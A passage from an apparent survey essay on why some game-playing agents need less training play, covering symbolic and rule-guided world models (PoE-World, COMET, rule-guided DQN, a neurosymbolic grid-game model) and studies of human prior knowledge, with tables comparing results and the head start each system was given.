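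Montezuma's Revenge is hard for neural agents because the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before reaching a key, the first thing that earns points. Getting there takes at least 100 actions, so an agent that explores at random hardly ever learns that the key is worth anything. PoE-World doesn't have to learn this because its planner is given a goal, usually an object to touch, and searches the model for a route there. Piriyakulkij and colleagues state that they do not address exploration or learning what brings reward. The planner is also unreliable, reaching the key in five of nine tries. The table counts repeated tries with the same model as part of training.

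The object lists came from OCAtari. The researchers had to correct its errors by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching. Someone new to the code could read any one of the programs, but the model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines.

In another test, PPO first trained inside the learned model and then moved to the real game of Pong. It outplayed a random agent after 200,000 real steps, compared with a million without the earlier training. The model can therefore reduce the amount of real play needed even when a neural network makes the decisions.

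In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) recovered equations for Pong and Freeway from one human-played game of each, about 8,000 steps. Their method, COMET, searches for formulas that link the objects on the screen to the console's memory, such as "the ball's height is this byte minus 14", and then for formulas that describe how those bytes change. COMET had direct access to the memory, which players don't have, and the study did not train an agent on the equations.

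COMET also wrongly concluded that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, because that simple formula fits almost every frame. The opponent actually chases the ball. The same correlation misled the Pong agents, and writing the model as equations did not remove it. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether this directly changes the paddle's speed.

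### Rules that guide a Q-learner

Rules can also save play without replacing the Q-network, as in the rule-guided DQN of Veronese and colleagues. Its rules came from other researchers' agents. Each action a gets a weight:

w(a) = ρ if the rules suggest the action, and 1 − ρ if they do not

The confidence ρ was 0.8 in the main tests. When the agent explores, it picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. DoorKey, the game with the locked door, has five actions. If the rules suggest only "pick up", that action has a weight of 0.8 and the other four have 0.2 each, so the agent picks it with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, instead of the usual 0.2.

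When the agent is not exploring, it multiplies every Q-value before taking the highest:

adjusted Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) × (1 + ε × w(a))

Here ε is the share of exploratory moves, which falls during training. Suppose the network gives "pick up" 0.50 and "forward" 0.60. With invented stages of training, the adjusted values are:

| ε | Pick up (suggested) | Forward | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 × 1.40 = 0.70 | 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.66 | Pick up |
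| 0.3 | 0.50 × 1.24 = 0.62 | 0.60 × 1.06 = 0.64 | Forward |

The rules determine the chosen action early in training, but the network's Q-values can outweigh them later. In DoorKey, ε never fell below 0.3, so the rules kept some influence to the end of training. The formula also needs positive Q-values, because multiplying a negative one by a larger factor lowers it. Neither test game has negative rewards, so this is a problem only when the network wrongly estimates a negative value.

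The DoorKey rules came from a 5-by-5 grid with one key. On an 8-by-8 grid, they made no clear difference with one key, but with two or four keys the guided agent earned more than twice as much reward as plain DQN. On a 16-by-16 grid, the guided agent was the only one to do acceptably with one or two keys, and every method did badly with four. Adjusting the Q-values alone gave nearly all of the benefit, while guided exploration helped mainly at the start. The agent did worse when ρ was 0.5 or less, and also when it was close to 1, because the rules don't fully fit the harder games.

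These savings are relative, since training still took 3 to 10 million steps in DoorKey and 250,000 in the other test game. These counts exclude the play that produced the rules. Veronese and colleagues also tuned DQN on the easy versions and kept those settings for the hard ones. This tests transfer fairly, but DQN might have closed some of the gap with new settings.

### When the rules of the game come for free

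Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. They supplied the complete rules of two grid games and trained only a network that recognises what is in each cell. Without labels for the cells, the network learned from the rules and from facts about whole recorded games, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. Under the rules, for example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell to its right must contain a wall.

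The researchers varied the number of recorded games from 50 to 3,200 and measured how accurately the network recognised the contents of the cells. Accuracy was almost perfect throughout, though slightly lower in one game with only 50 recordings. In the sliding puzzle Ice Slider, 50 recordings contain at most 1,000 moves.

LeWM, a neural world model trained for comparison, has to learn how the game works. A probe trained on the correct labels showed that its internal values held accurate information about single pictures. But its predictions got worse with every imagined step, and they worsened sooner when it was trained on less data. In Ice Slider, the symbolic model solved every test puzzle, while LeWM solved 69.1%. When the plan had to be as short as possible, the symbolic model still solved them all, but LeWM solved only 3.6%.

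LeWM had some help, including a reward at every frame and new pictures during each attempt, but the symbolic model had the rules. In one test, a door in a two-room maze began to open and close at every step. The researchers gave the symbolic model the new rules, and it solved 94.9% of the mazes without retraining. LeWM had no way to learn about the change and solved 7.2%. The study therefore measures how much data it takes to connect pictures to known rules, which is a much smaller task than learning a game.

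### What people know before they play

Human players also start with knowledge that the two hours of Atari practice leave out. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured its value by taking it away. They built a platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door, then redrew it so that familiar clues disappeared. The layout and the shortest solution stayed the same. A new group of 120 people played each version, without instructions about the goal:

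| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

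Knowing what a key is for helped players, but knowing that distinct objects are worth visiting and that similar-looking things behave alike helped more. In the last version, players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves left, but many gave up, and some who finished said they had to memorise the route.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity reward on a smaller game. It took about 4 million actions. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what could be climbed didn't slow it down, because it had no prior knowledge of these things. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, which builds in the assumption that similar things look alike.

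Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a game with a princess and several hidden rewards, people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Counting the head start

This table lists what each system had before its first counted step:

| System | Objects | Knowledge of the game | Earlier examples | Language model | Counted play |
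| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBF | None | None | None | None | 100,000 steps |
| Garnelo and colleagues' hybrid | Finds its own | Only nearby objects matter | 5,000 unlabelled pictures | None | About 20,000 steps |
| AXIOM | Finds its own | General assumptions about how objects look, move and interact | None | None | 10,000 steps |
| PoE-World | Lists from memory, corrected by hand | A test for contact and a goal | A demonstration of under 1,000 frames | GPT-4o | Up to 3,000 steps |
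| COMET | Lists from memory, and the memory itself | None | None, but a person plays | GPT-4o, to name variables | About 8,000 steps |
| Rule-guided DQN | Hand-written predicates | Rules from easy versions | The play behind those rules | None | 250,000 to 10 million steps |
| Andreoni and colleagues' model | Names of the object types | The complete rules | None | None | 50 to 3,200 recorded games |

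The BBF row is a little generous because its designers compared variants on the same 26 games, so its settings reflect far more than two hours of play. BBF still starts each game with no information about it, while the systems with the smallest counts generally start with the most information about the game.

Prior knowledge has the clearest effect of any explanation for why some approaches need less play. Giving AXIOM one distance per game moved it from behind both neural agents to ahead of them in Cross and Drive, and giving DQN a few rules more than doubled its return in DoorKey. But general knowledge isn't enough, since the language model that chose its own moves in Pong did no better than chance.

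Giving the agent a compact list of objects should also reduce the play it needs, since it doesn't have to learn to recognize them on the screen. But the list alone seems to help little. The PPO and PQN agents that Emunds and colleagues trained had object lists and still used 200 million frames, with modest scores in Seaquest.

Planning with a model can reduce the play needed whether or not the model is symbolic, as EfficientZero demonstrated. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave WorldCoder the same objects, demonstrations and planner as PoE-World. WorldCoder's model was also a program, but it left out the limits on how the player moves and predicted that the player could fly, and WorldCoder never reached the key. Writing the model in code was evidently not enough. PoE-World's advantage came from splitting its model into small parts that training could weight separately, and neural networks can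 have separate parts too.

That leaves symbolic form as the least tested explanation. A direct test would train a neural world model and a symbolic one on the same object lists and the same few thousand steps, with the same planner and goal. None of these studies made that comparison. Andreoni and colleagues came closest, but they wrote their symbolic model's rules by hand while the neural model had to learn them.
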